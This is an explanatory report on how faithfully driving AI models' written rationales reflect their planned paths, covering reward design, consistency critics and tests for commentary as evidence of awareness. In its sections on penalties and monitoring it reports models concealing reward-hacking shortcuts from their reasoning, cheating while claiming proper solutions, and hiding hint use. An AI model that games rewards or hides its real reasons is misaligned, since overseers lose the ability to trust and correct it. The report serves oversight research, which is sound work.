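The DriveMind dataset contains about 50,000 samples from recorded drives. Each sample combines camera views with a text description of the car's current motion, recent path and route. A model trained on it learns to produce an explanation and then a path. GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations. It was given the path the car went on to take and instructed to write as though it were predicting. The explanations therefore lead to the right manoeuvre, but, like those in AutoVLA's training data, they were written with the outcome already given.

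The table gives planning scores out of 100 for three-second paths. Open-loop scoring compares the plan with the recorded drive. In closed-loop scoring, the plan moves a simulated car, but other traffic doesn't react to it. "Vehicle data" means the text about motion, recent path and route.

| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, vehicle data and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
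| Images and vehicle data | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Vehicle data only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images, reasoning and vehicle data without the recent path | 82.82 | 87.93 |
| Images and reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Leaving out the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the images, made almost no difference to performance, but removing the vehicle data caused a large drop. Song and colleagues conclude that the models planned mainly by extending the car's recent movement, and that the reasoning was a by-product.

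The blind model could score 92 because the test has too few situations in which seeing the road matters, so words about the road have little chance to help. Over three seconds, most cars keep doing roughly what they were doing. Song and colleagues accept that the high scores reflect a weakness in the evaluation. Their main comparison also has no model that lacked both the reasoning and the vehicle data, so it doesn't show whether reasoning helps when a model can't use that data as a shortcut.

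Retraining also tests something different from editing. A network that never learns to write explanations may learn another way to plan that works equally well, so its performance doesn't tell us whether a network with explanations uses them. To find out, we would have to give the network that writes explanations wrong ones and see whether its plans change, as Manalu and colleagues did with their models.

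Song and colleagues did test some finished models. In one test, they mirrored the record of the car's recent path, so that a car that had moved over from the left appeared to have come from the right. Two models consistently reversed their planned direction. One of them often wrote a correct argument for turning left, based on the unchanged images, and then planned a right turn. In another test, they added a sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's forward speed, and the endpoints of the two models' planned paths moved by 8.7 and 7.6 metres, more than the width of two lanes.

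A later version of the paper adds a test closer to the editing experiments. Song and colleagues swapped the decision sentence in a trained model and left everything else alone, and the model's planning score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. This partly answers the objection about retraining, but the score measures how good a path is, so the swap could have changed the path substantially without lowering the score much. The test also didn't compare the swap with a paraphrase.

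In both studies, the evidence from finished models suggests that they rely on something other than the words, but what they rely on differs. Song and colleagues' models depended mostly on vehicle data and barely on their cameras. In the other study, blanking the cameras moved the paths of all four models by more than two metres on average, so those models were using the camera images.

### Responding to a hazard without mentioning it

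Weak coupling between the model's rationale and the car's path is evidence that the rationale doesn't explain the path. The car could still be aware of the hazard, because information about the hazard can affect the path without passing through the rationale.

A tester can separate the two routes by changing the scene and the words independently. The table extends the invented crossing example and gives the distance the car plans to cover in four seconds.

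| Scene | Words: "Slow for the pedestrian" | Words: "Keep speed, the crossing is clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian visible | 28.0 m | 30.6 m |
| Pedestrian erased | 37.5 m | 40.0 m |

Changing only the words makes a difference of about 2.5 metres, while erasing the pedestrian makes a difference of more than nine metres, whichever sentence the path decoder receives. This car responds to the pedestrian mainly through its cameras and would brake even if it had written that the crossing was clear. An auditor who relied on that rationale would wrongly conclude that the car hadn't noticed anybody.

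The top and bottom rows also measure awareness without words. If removing only the pedestrian from the image changes the path, the network must have registered the pedestrian. This test is a driving model's closest equivalent to the button in a hazard perception test, and it has a similar weakness. An unchanged path doesn't prove that the model missed the pedestrian, because it may have registered the pedestrian and rightly kept its speed if the pedestrian was walking away from the road.

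If the car's driving depended more on the model's written rationale, the rationale would explain the driving better, but mistakes in it would be more dangerous. Suppose a model wrongly writes "the crossing is clear" while its cameras show a pedestrian. It will probably brake anyway if its words have little effect on its driving, but it would drive on if its path followed them closely. Developers who want the words to control the car therefore need to make them accurate first.

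## What training for better explanations does to their value as evidence

Developers can train a model further if its explanations are inaccurate or its path hardly depends on them, but better explanations aren't necessarily better evidence of what the model is aware of. Coaching can lead a human learner to say more without noticing more. Likewise, a driving model can learn to write what a good driver would say without using those words to decide how to drive.

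Developers can train a model to imitate good explanations, reward it for good driving, or reward it for explanations that a judge finds grounded and consistent. Nvidia used all three methods to train Alpamayo-R1. Each method has a different effect on the value of a sentence such as "slowing for the pedestrian" as evidence of what the model is aware of.

### Imitating good explanations

In the imitation stage, the model sees a scene together with an annotator's explanation and the path that an expert drove. Training adjusts the network to make that explanation and path more probable. The quantity that training increases is the sum of two parts:

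log p(words, path | scene) = log p(words | scene) + log p(path | scene, words)

Training rewards the model for writing explanations that match the annotator's, and the model can partly achieve this by guessing. Suppose 70% of the training explanations for slowing at a crossing mention a pedestrian. A model that can't make out pedestrians does best by mentioning one 70% of the time when it slows at a crossing, whether or not anyone is there. Its commentary will often match the annotator's, but its mention of a pedestrian is not evidence that one is there.

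The part for the path improves when the path resembles the expert's, whether or not the model used the words to plan it.

*Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges both problems, warning that imitation can leave a model citing causes that aren't in the scene and planning paths that contradict its explanations. The model also gets no feedback on its own mistakes at this stage. It learns to plan from the annotator's explanations, although on the road it has to plan from explanations it generates itself.

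### Rewarding the driving alone

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several outputs for the same scene, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on the path, the words matter only if they help the model plan.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter and colleagues tested whether Alpamayo's explanations improve along with its driving. They compared checkpoints (saved versions of the network) from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. An annotator saw the camera image and both explanations, and judged whether the explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which checkpoint had planned a path closer to the recorded one, separately for sideways position and for distance along the road.

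Sideways position improved most reliably when the annotator preferred the newer checkpoint's explanation, but it also improved when both explanations were equally ungrounded and when the older one was better. When the two explanations were of similar quality, distance along the road improved about as often whether they were grounded or ungrounded. Foutter and colleagues call the connection between better reasoning and better paths inconclusive.

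That is a fair description, since dividing 200 samples into six categories leaves some categories small. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding the driving, because Nvidia's published recipe rewards explanations too. Even a strong connection would not have shown that the path depended on the words, because better perception of the road could improve both separately.

Developers often penalize a model for drifting too far from its imitation-trained version. *Alpamayo-R1* uses such a penalty to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the rewards. But if only the path earns a reward, the penalty favors changing the model's driving while keeping its explanations the same. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that general language models trained with this kind of penalty learned to cheat on their tasks while their written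 reasoning described solving them properly. A driving model might similarly learn to brake in response to new cues while still giving the reasons it learned by imitation.

### Nvidia's three rewards

Nvidia's reinforcement learning for Alpamayo-R1 scores the explanation, the path and the match between them. A large reasoning model grades the explanation from 0 to 5, using the latest camera images and a reference explanation. To get a 5, Alpamayo-R1's explanation must give the same behaviour and causes as the reference. Roughly correct behaviour with incomplete or slightly incorrect reasoning gets a 3.

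To score the match, a program converts the path into basic manoeuvres such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and compares them with those described in the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering agree, and 0 if either disagrees or the program can't interpret the text. The score for the path penalises distance from the expert's path, collisions and abrupt changes in acceleration.

Training then compares each output's total reward with the average for its group:

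advantage = reward − average reward of the group

The table shows four invented outputs for the clip of the lorry beside the crossing, where the expert slowed for a pedestrian. For simplicity, the total is the sum of the judge's mark divided by five, the match, and one point if the path slows.

| Words | Path | Judge's mark | Match | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow for the pedestrian" | Slows | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | +1.05 |
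| "Slow for the pedestrian" | Keeps speed | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.95 |
| "Slow for the parked lorry" | Slows | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | +0.65 |
| "Keep speed, the road is clear" | Keeps speed | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.75 |

The match reward is useful because it discourages the model from saying it will slow down and then keeping its speed. But the output in the top row earns 3.0 however the model produced it. Suppose the model slowed only because the car was already losing speed, the kind of cue Song and colleagues' models relied on. The judge would give the honest explanation, "slowing because the car is already slowing", a lower mark than "slow for the pedestrian", because it rewards the expert's reason for slowing even when the model had a different one.

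*Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning improved the quality of the explanations by 45%, as graded by a large reasoning model, and the agreement between the explanations and the path by 37%. These measures closely resemble the rewards used in training, so the gains mainly show that the training worked as designed.

During training, the language model also predicts the path as a series of tokens, which, according to the paper, makes reinforcement learning easier. On the road, the separate path decoder plans the path instead. Any agreement the language model learns between its words and its path tokens therefore applies to the car's actual driving only if it carries over to the decoder.

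### Five checks from scene to path

Foutter and colleagues argue that agreement between words and path is too weak a standard, because the reasoning in between may be ungrounded or contradictory. Their planner writes a description of the scene, a justification for what it will do, and a manoeuvre chosen from fixed lists for speed and steering. It then produces a six-second path made up of 24 points. The researchers check five pairs of these outputs for consistency. The examples in the table are invented.

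| Check | What has to agree | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Description and camera image | The description mentions a cyclist who isn't there |
| Justification | Justification and description | The justification relies on a red light that the description doesn't mention |
| Manoeuvre | Manoeuvre and justification | The justification calls for giving way, but the manoeuvre is to hold a set speed |
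| Path and manoeuvre | Path and manoeuvre | The manoeuvre is "yield", but the path keeps to 30 miles per hour |
| Path and justification | Path and justification | The justification calls for a full stop, but the path only slows to 20 miles per hour |

Comparing the path directly with the justification catches inconsistencies that comparing each step with the one before can miss. For example, a planner could justify a full stop, choose "yield" and then only slow down. An output is fully consistent only if it passes all five checks.

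To turn the checks into a reward, the researchers trained a critic called Pinocchio, a small vision-language model, to estimate the probability that each check passes. Its training examples came from a pool of 40,000 outputs. Some contained deliberate contradictions, made by swapping parts between outputs or having Google's Gemini model rewrite a part. On 250 outputs not used in training, the critic's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent cases) was 87%. It was least accurate on the justification check, at 78%.

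The reward is the sum of the logarithms of the critic's five probabilities, so one glaring contradiction lowers it more than several slight doubts do. Five probabilities of 0.9 give a reward of −0.53, while four of 0.99 and one of 0.05 give −3.04.

### Why a consistent output may still be unfaithful

Foutter and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Their ideal is a planner in which each step depends only on the step before:

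p(words, path | scene) = p(description | scene) × p(justification | description) × p(manoeuvre | justification) × p(path | manoeuvre)

In such a planner, everything relevant in the path comes from the manoeuvre, everything relevant in the manoeuvre comes from the justification, and so on back to the scene. A perfect checker would therefore find that every pair agrees, so a planner whose outputs contradict each other doesn't work in this ideal way.

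A planner could pass every check without using its words to choose its path. It could work out the path directly from the camera images and separately write a description, justification and manoeuvre that fit. Deleting all its words would then leave the path unchanged. The researchers state this limitation clearly, and say that detecting such a planner would require changing its words and seeing whether its path changes.

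Even the claim that consistency is necessary needs care, because the proof assumes that a step which depends on the previous one agrees with it. Suppose a planner mistakes a rubbish bin for a pedestrian, writes "pedestrian ahead" and brakes because of what it wrote. It fails the scene check, but its words correctly explain the braking. A planner can therefore fail the check because it made a mistake, even if it acted on what it wrote.

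The ideal is also too strict for a car. "Yield, keep to the lane" leaves out how far away the crossing is, so a practical planner also needs the camera images to decide where to stop. Foutter and colleagues themselves call the assumption strong.

### Which rewards made words and driving agree

The researchers trained their planner on American roads and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. All versions began with the same imitation training. The table gives the mean path error in metres and the percentage of outputs that Gemini judged to pass each check.

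| Training | Path error | All five checks | Scene | Justification | Manoeuvre | Path and manoeuvre | Path and justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 68.5 | 95.1 | 60.1 | 43.2 |
| Path reward | 4.17 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 72.7 | 95.5 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| Judge | 4.28 | 57.5 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 97.4 | 78.3 | 64.8 |
| Critic | 4.32 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 86.4 | 97.3 | 82.5 | 71.1 |
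| Predictive reasoning | 5.55 | 25.0 | 45.7 | 67.5 | 95.2 | 51.6 | 38.0 |
| Swapped reasoning | 4.20 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 75.5 | 95.6 | 73.4 | 58.3 |

Rewarding only the path, with no reward for better explanations, raised full consistency by almost 16 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the two checks that involve the path, while the scene check rose by less than four points. This is probably because the planner had learned its explanations from descriptions of expert driving, so its paths fitted those explanations better as they became more like the expert's.

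The critic produced the highest overall consistency. Its average path error was about 16 centimetres (4%) larger than with the path reward alone, which is a small increase compared with the improvement of almost two metres over imitation. Results on about 15,000 American scenes were similar, with full consistency of 64.8% for the critic, 62.4% for the judge and 47.4% for the path reward.

But the planner with the best overall score doesn't give the best commentary for every purpose. Training with the judge, which compared the planner's reasoning with the expert's, produced the best-grounded scene descriptions, so that planner is the better choice for finding out whether the car has noticed a pedestrian. Training with the critic did more to make the path match the words, so that planner's commentary is a better guide to what the car will do next. Even with the critic, 31% of the scene descriptions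 failed the check against the camera image.

The last two rows show attempts to reward the connection more directly. One rewarded reasoning that helped predict the final answer, and it left the planner slightly less consistent than imitation training had. The other scored the planner's reasoning by substituting reasoning from a store of other outputs. In principle this comes closest to rewarding a planner for using its stated reasoning, but consistency scores were almost the same as with the path reward alone. The reward may have failed, or it may have made the planner rely more on its reasoning in a way that consistency checks can't detect. Editing the trained planner's reasoning would show which happened.

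### Gemini as author, labeller and judge

Gemini wrote the explanations that the planner imitated, labelled the outputs that trained the critic and judged the final results. If Gemini tends to make a particular mistake, the critic can learn that mistake and reward the planner for making it, and Gemini can then count the result as an improvement.

Foutter and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with those of four human annotators on 100 outputs. Excluding ties, Gemini agreed with the majority on 87% to 95% of outputs, depending on the check. The annotators also disagreed among themselves, especially about whether a description fitted the image. Gemini was mostly within the range of human disagreement, except on the justification check, where it agreed with individual annotators less than they agreed with one another.

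This reasonably supports using Gemini to label ordinary outputs. But the 100 outputs came from the pool that the researchers collected to train the critic. Reinforcement learning then rewards whatever scores well, including outputs that the critic wrongly accepts, so a judge that was reliable before this training may be less reliable after it. People would have to label outputs from the finished planners to rule this out. The comparison between rewards may also favour the critic, because Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and did the final marking.

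Gemini's instructions create another problem. They tell it to pass a justification that makes no specific claim about how the car will move, and not to treat soft language as such a claim. A planner can therefore improve its score by becoming vaguer. If a share *s* of its justifications make a specific claim, and the path carries out a share *r* of those claims, then

pass rate = 1 − s × (1 − r)

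With *s* at 80% and *r* at 50%, the pass rate is 60%. If the planner makes specific claims only 60% of the time and still carries out half of them, the pass rate rises to 70%. The critic's actual advantage over the path reward on this check was 12 points. Nothing suggests vagueness explains all of it, but counting specific claims before and after training would show how much it contributed.

Under the instructions, Gemini should fail a scene description that includes something absent from the image or contradicted by it, but not one that leaves something out. "A two-lane road with a parked lorry" passes even if a pedestrian is standing beside the lorry. As with Nvidia's labelling rules, if a description doesn't mention a pedestrian, that is therefore weak evidence that the planner missed one.

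The justification check also differs from the main text's account of it. According to the main text, the check compares the justification with the scene description, but the instructions tell Gemini to compare it with the camera image and ignore the scene description. A justification that relies on a pedestrian visible in the image can therefore pass even if the planner's scene description mentioned no people, although that omission would break the chain of reasoning the check is supposed to test.

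### Sixty-six inserted hazards

To test the planners on rarer events, Foutter and colleagues had Gemini add hazards such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 of the German scenes. Gemini then judged whether a planner's words and path were each an appropriate response to the hazard, and whether the planner chose the path for the reason it gave.

| Planner | Words responded | Path responded | Both responded, for the stated reason |
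|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the critic | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained with the judge | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained with the path reward | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The paper describes the critic's result as 1.6 times that of Alpamayo 1.5. The difference is five scenes against three, which could easily be chance. Alpamayo 1.5 also differs from the other planners in much more than its rewards. The low scores across the table are better supported than the ranking.

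In one scene that illustrates the researchers' goal, a cyclist appeared in the road. The planner trained with the path reward wrote that it should slow down but sped up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing. The critic-trained planner mentioned the cyclist and braked.

More often, though, that planner's path responded to a hazard when its commentary didn't. The path responded in 21 scenes and the commentary in only 12, so in at least nine scenes an observer relying on the commentary would have underestimated what the car had registered. The planner trained with the judge gave the best-grounded descriptions of ordinary scenes, but its commentary responded to only six of the hazards. It may have learned to write what experts usually write, which would help little with an unusual hazard such as a fire in the road.

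### When a penalty makes the words less informative

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which developers accidentally applied a penalty to a general model's written reasoning, which made the reasoning less informative. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which here means getting a good score without doing the task as intended.

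Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. Language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The model failed to mention 11.2% of the shortcuts it took at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the process that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned.

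If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would become 126 by the end. The model would go from mentioning 89 and concealing 11 to mentioning 80 and concealing 46. An overseer who counted only the mentions would see a slight improvement, although the number of concealed shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that adding a monitor of the model's reasoning to the reward could produce more capable and better-aligned agents when the optimisation was light. But a developer who sees early gains from such a reward can't assume that further training with it will be safe.

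Like other models, a driving model whose reward depends on its explanation can earn that reward by changing only the explanation. Suppose a model slows at junctions only when the car ahead slows, and sometimes says so in its rationale. If a judge gives that rationale a low score because a good driver would have looked at the traffic light, the model can learn to write about the light while still copying the car ahead, and the developer would lose the only sentence that revealed the fault.

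Other parts of Google's result apply less easily to driving. The general model reasoned in text about shortcuts, so an overseer could learn something from the text about how it reached its answer. A driving model's one-sentence rationale may never have shown how the model chose its path. If so, training can't hide a plan in the rationale, because the sentence never contained one. Driving developers can also check behaviour more easily, because a simple program can compare the planned path with "slowing down", whereas a shortcut in software may be hard to find without the model's own account of it. But the program can't check the reason, because "slowing for the light" and "slowing because the car ahead slowed" fit the same path.

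### When the path has to follow the words

A reward strengthens the link between words and driving only if a model that uses its words earns more than one that doesn't. In ordinary traffic the difference may be small. Suppose that 95% of good responses to a scene are to slow down, and that a model chooses its words and its path independently at that rate. They will agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

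Making the path follow the words would raise the agreement by less than ten points. Now suppose that the car is behind a parked lorry, and that waiting and pulling out are equally reasonable. Independent choices would agree only half the time, so a model could double its reward for matching by planning whatever it had just written. Scenes with more than one good answer therefore put much more pressure on the path to follow the words than scenes with an obvious one. (The pressure disappears if the network settles on an answer before it writes anything, because the words and the path can then both follow from that.)

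Nvidia's choice of training scenes may help with this. *Alpamayo-R1* concentrates reinforcement learning on scenes where the model's likely outputs differ from those that earn high rewards, and mixes in a similar proportion of random scenes. This selection should include many scenes where the model's words and path conflict, though Nvidia doesn't choose scenes for having several good answers.

A judge that only compares the text with an expert's explanation doesn't train the path to match the words. It can still make the words more accurate, as it did on the German roads, which helps anyone who wants to know what the cameras have picked up. If training has strengthened the link between words and driving, editing the rationale should move the path further after training than before, and a higher consistency score can't replace that comparison.

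## How to test a commentary and what oversight can use it for

A developer who wants to know what "slowing for the pedestrian" is worth as evidence has to measure it, on the version of the model that will drive the car. The tester should take these steps in order:

1. State exactly what somebody will infer from the words.
2. Choose the hazards, and a sign that the model has registered them, without using the words.
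3. Run the same clips with the commentary on and off.
4. Score mentions within a time window, and penalise mentions of absent hazards.
5. Edit the words and see whether the path changes.
6. Repeat the whole test on unseen scenes after each retraining.

### Choosing the hazards

A good test of whether the car has registered a pedestrian is to add or remove the pedestrian and see whether the planned path changes. To test whether the car slowed because of what it wrote, the tester has to edit the words and see whether the car still slows.

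In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu and colleagues erased only objects that the models had already named. That suited their purpose, but a test limited to named objects can't show how often a model responds to something it doesn't mention. To interpret a model's failure to mention a hazard, a tester has to list the hazards in the video, or insert them, before reading any commentary.

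Bad editing can spoil the comparison. Manalu and colleagues had five people give each of three object-removal tools a score out of 5. The best averaged 4.61, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, probably because it also removed shadows and reflections. The researchers still had to discard clips that showed traces of the removed object, such as the red glare of an erased vehicle's tail lights.

The tester also has to decide how big a change counts as a response. The tester should run both versions of a clip with the same random seed, then repeat the comparison with several other seeds. Erasing something irrelevant, such as a bin on the far pavement, gives a baseline. If erasing the bin moves the path by 0.3 metres, a shift of 0.3 metres after erasing the pedestrian doesn't count as a response.

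All the hazards should require the car to slow down or steer away. A second criterion, such as a probe or the model's own object detections, also helps for hazards that the model registers but doesn't act on.

### Running and scoring the clips

Some models can drive with or without writing a rationale. Suppose one responds to 90 out of 100 hazards when it writes and 82 when it doesn't. If the developer ships it with the text turned off, the results with commentary overstate how well the car will respond to hazards. Tests should also include the time the model spends writing in its response time.

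The scoring window can open at the first frame in which the hazard is visible and close when the car can no longer avoid it. A mention should count only if it picks out the hazard, so "pedestrian by the lorry" counts and "watching for hazards" doesn't. (A mention before the window opens may be good anticipation, and the tester should record it separately.) The tester then scores the same clips with the hazard erased, and subtracts:

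score = H − F

Here H is the share of hazards that the model mentions in time, and F is the share of the edited clips in which it mentions the missing hazard anyway. A stock phrase that the model writes in both versions of every clip scores zero.

### Editing the words and testing again

Before editing a rationale, the tester should write down what path the new words call for, so that a shift in some other direction isn't counted as following the edit. The editing procedure is also worth checking. Manalu and colleagues did this by feeding each model its own unedited rationale and having it plan the path again.

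*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recommends tests of this kind for language models in general and gives two warnings about interpreting the results. First, an edited text may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model may behave oddly for that reason alone. Second, networks often have several routes to the same answer, and another route can take over when a tester blocks one. If the car's path stays the same after the tester deletes a sentence, the car didn't need that sentence, but the sentence may still have influenced the path when it was there.

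Retraining can change any of these results. A UN paper on AI in vehicles treats a retrained system as a new version that needs to be validated and assessed again, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes papers on vehicle regulation. The commentary also needs to be tested again, even if the update was only meant to improve the driving.

The new test should use scenes that did not appear in training or earlier rounds of testing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that developers can influence a model's written reasoning without rewarding it. If they use the reasoning to find faults, fix the training and try again, they may select models whose reasoning doesn't reveal the remaining faults. A developer who retrains a driving model until it passes a fixed commentary test would be doing much the same thing.

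### When a fuller commentary tells an observer less

Suppose that a tester has run enough clips to collect 100 hazards that a model responds to and 100 that it doesn't. The model mentions 80 of the first hundred and 40 of the second. For now, treat a changed path as the sign that the model was aware of the hazard. Bayes' theorem then gives

odds after a mention = odds before × 80/40

odds after silence = odds before × 20/60

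So a mention doubles the odds that the model is aware of the hazard, and silence cuts them to a third. If the model responds to 90% of such hazards on the road, the odds start at 9 to 1. A mention raises them to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%, and silence lowers them to 3 to 1, or 75%.

The developer then coaches the model to give fuller commentary. The model now mentions 95 of the hazards it responds to and 90 of those it doesn't respond to. The table assumes that the driving hasn't changed.

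| | Before coaching | After coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of awareness after a mention | 94.7% | 90.5% |
| Chance of awareness after silence | 75.0% | 81.8% |
| Hazards mentioned, per 1,000 on the road | 760 | 945 |
| Hazards without a response but with a mention, per 1,000 | 40 | 90 |
| Hazards with neither a response nor a mention, per 1,000 | 60 | 10 |

After coaching, the model mentions more hazards, but each mention barely changes the probability that it is aware of the hazard. Its silence is less informative too. Before coaching, an engineer who investigated every silence would have found 60 of the 100 hazards the car failed to respond to, but afterwards would find only 10.

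The 90% figure has to come from the road or from a representative set of clips, because the tester deliberately collected a test set in which the model missed half of the hazards. For a harder type of hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a lorry, the model might respond only half the time. Before coaching, a mention would then raise the chance of awareness from 50% to 67%, and silence would lower it to 25%.

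A hundred hazards of each kind is also a fairly small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the 75% figure after silence is about 66% to 82%. Averaging over different hazards can mislead, since a model may mention pedestrians reliably but often leave out stationary cars.

If a mention of a pedestrian doubles the odds and a detection by the model's detector triples them, the two together multiply the odds by six only if the commentary and the detector make their mistakes independently. They may share a vision encoder, and then they will tend to miss the same pedestrians.

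A developer can measure what the words add by predicting the car's response from the detections alone, then from the detections and the words together. Similarly, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that a language model's written reasoning, however clear, can't help anyone monitor the model if it contains no information beyond what was in the model's instructions.

### Monitoring is a lower bar than explanation

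Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from several leading AI companies, want developers to monitor the "chain of thought", the text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. They give two reasons why this might work. First, a model has to write down its reasoning when a task is hard enough. The networks behind nearly all leading language models can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps per token, so a longer chain of steps has to pass through the text. Second, a model may tend to write out its reasoning even on easier tasks that don't require it, though Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less robust.

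Monitoring models' written reasoning has still been useful, because models that cheat on a task have sometimes written "Let's hack" first. But Korbak and colleagues accept that monitoring "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety" when a model doesn't need to write its reasoning down.

That warning applies to most driving. A version of Alpamayo-R1 plans paths without writing anything, so a network of this kind doesn't need to write a sentence to brake for a pedestrian. Written reasoning might be necessary for harder tasks, such as working out which lane is open from a police officer's gestures and two contradictory signs. For ordinary hazards, an overseer has to rely on the model's tendency to write down what matters, and training can change that tendency.

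Barez and colleagues object to treating written reasoning as an explanation. They consider a rationale faithful only if it is sound, affected the answer and includes all the relevant causes. They describe experiments in which researchers planted a hint in a question. Two 2025 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, usually gave the hinted answer but acknowledged the hint only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. Barez and colleagues also estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought present it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

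The two positions are compatible, and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both papers. A monitor is worth having if it catches some failures that would otherwise get through, even if it misses many, but an explanation has to be right about the particular case. In the worked example, the model's silences before coaching would have been useful for monitoring, since they picked out 60 of the 100 hazards the car failed to respond to. But a mention of a hazard couldn't have explained why the car slowed on any one occasion.

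Researchers dispute whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments confuse an unfaithful account with an incomplete one. Any short text has to leave out most of what a large network computes. In some models, more than half of the rationales that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. The distinction seems right for driving, where a one-sentence rationale that mentions the pedestrian but not the wet road may be incomplete but faithful. But if the commentary doesn't mention a cyclist, an overseer can't tell from it whether the car has registered one, even if the omission counts only as incompleteness.

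Measuring how readable a commentary is won't help much. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper, proposes having a language model score written reasoning for legibility and coverage, roughly whether a reader can follow it and whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer. "Slowing for the pedestrian" would score well on both, even if the car was slowing for a bend.

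More encouragingly, *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training models specifically for monitorability made them easier to monitor, including models whose reasoning had become less informative. Whether the gains last through further training is still unknown. A developer could try the same with a driving model, but would have to judge the result by a test like the one above, because fuller commentary could also be a sign that the model had become harder to monitor.

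### Live warnings

The most demanding use of a commentary is to warn a passenger or remote operator in time to prevent a crash. The worst error here is mentioning a hazard the car isn't responding to, because this reassures the person who could have stepped in. In the worked example, this error occurred for 40 of every 1,000 hazards before coaching and 90 afterwards.

Silence about a hazard is a poor warning that the model has missed it. Before coaching, the model didn't mention 240 of every 1,000 hazards but responded well to 180 of those, so three out of four alarms triggered by silence would have been false. A passenger also can't notice that the car hasn't mentioned a cyclist without first noticing the cyclist. Software could check for omissions, but it would need a list of the hazards in the scene from another detector, and most of the monitoring would then depend on that detector rather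 than on the commentary.

A mismatch between the words and the path is a more practical trigger, because software can detect it without information about what is on the road. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful when having the model try again takes few resources. Alpamayo-R1 generates paths quickly enough for a car to plan a second one after every mismatch, but the car couldn't brake hard or alert the passenger every time.

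A display for passengers should therefore show the commentary with the planned path and the detected road users, and indicate when the model wrote it. A request to take over needs a stronger signal than a sentence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed in October 2026 that such a request should use more than one kind of signal, with warnings that escalate if the user doesn't respond.

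Showing the commentary to customers may also make it less reliable. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend that developers let users see a model's reasoning, because this could create pressure to train the reasoning to look safe. If customers complained about alarming remarks, a carmaker would have a reason to train the model to make fewer of them.

### Debugging

Engineers looking for faults can make better use of an unreliable commentary, because they can check its remarks by rerunning the clip. A wrong remark wastes their time. The most serious errors are those that repeatedly lead them to the wrong part of the system.

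Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, then reports "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believed the report would look for a detection failure, when the fault was in the classification. They could find the real fault in the detection log, which would contain an object in the right place with the wrong label. If the model has no separate detector, a probe may reveal the same error.

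Commentary can still help engineers decide which drives to review. A fleet records far more driving than anyone can watch. Engineers should find a higher share of faults than in a random sample if they search for drives where the commentary doesn't match the car's path, or where it includes something the detectors didn't find. They can then treat the stated reason for an action as a hypothesis to test. For example, if the commentary gives a lorry as the reason for slowing, they can erase the lorry from the model's input and check whether the car still slows.

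This search isn't enough on its own because it can't find faults that come with normal-sounding commentary. After coaching, the commentary in the worked example mentioned 90 of every 100 hazards that the model failed to respond to. Engineers could roughly estimate how many faults they were missing by checking a random sample of all drives.

### Crash investigation

An investigator has a single event to explain, and it is an unusual one. The 90% in the worked example applies to hazards in general, but most hazards don't end in a crash. Suppose that, among cases where a car has hit a pedestrian, the model had registered the pedestrian only 30% of the time. A mention in the log would raise that to 46%, even with the figures from before coaching. So after a crash, a log that contains "slowing for the pedestrian" could still leave it more likely than not that the model never registered the pedestrian.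 (The mention rates may well be different in crashes too, which makes the log harder still to interpret.)

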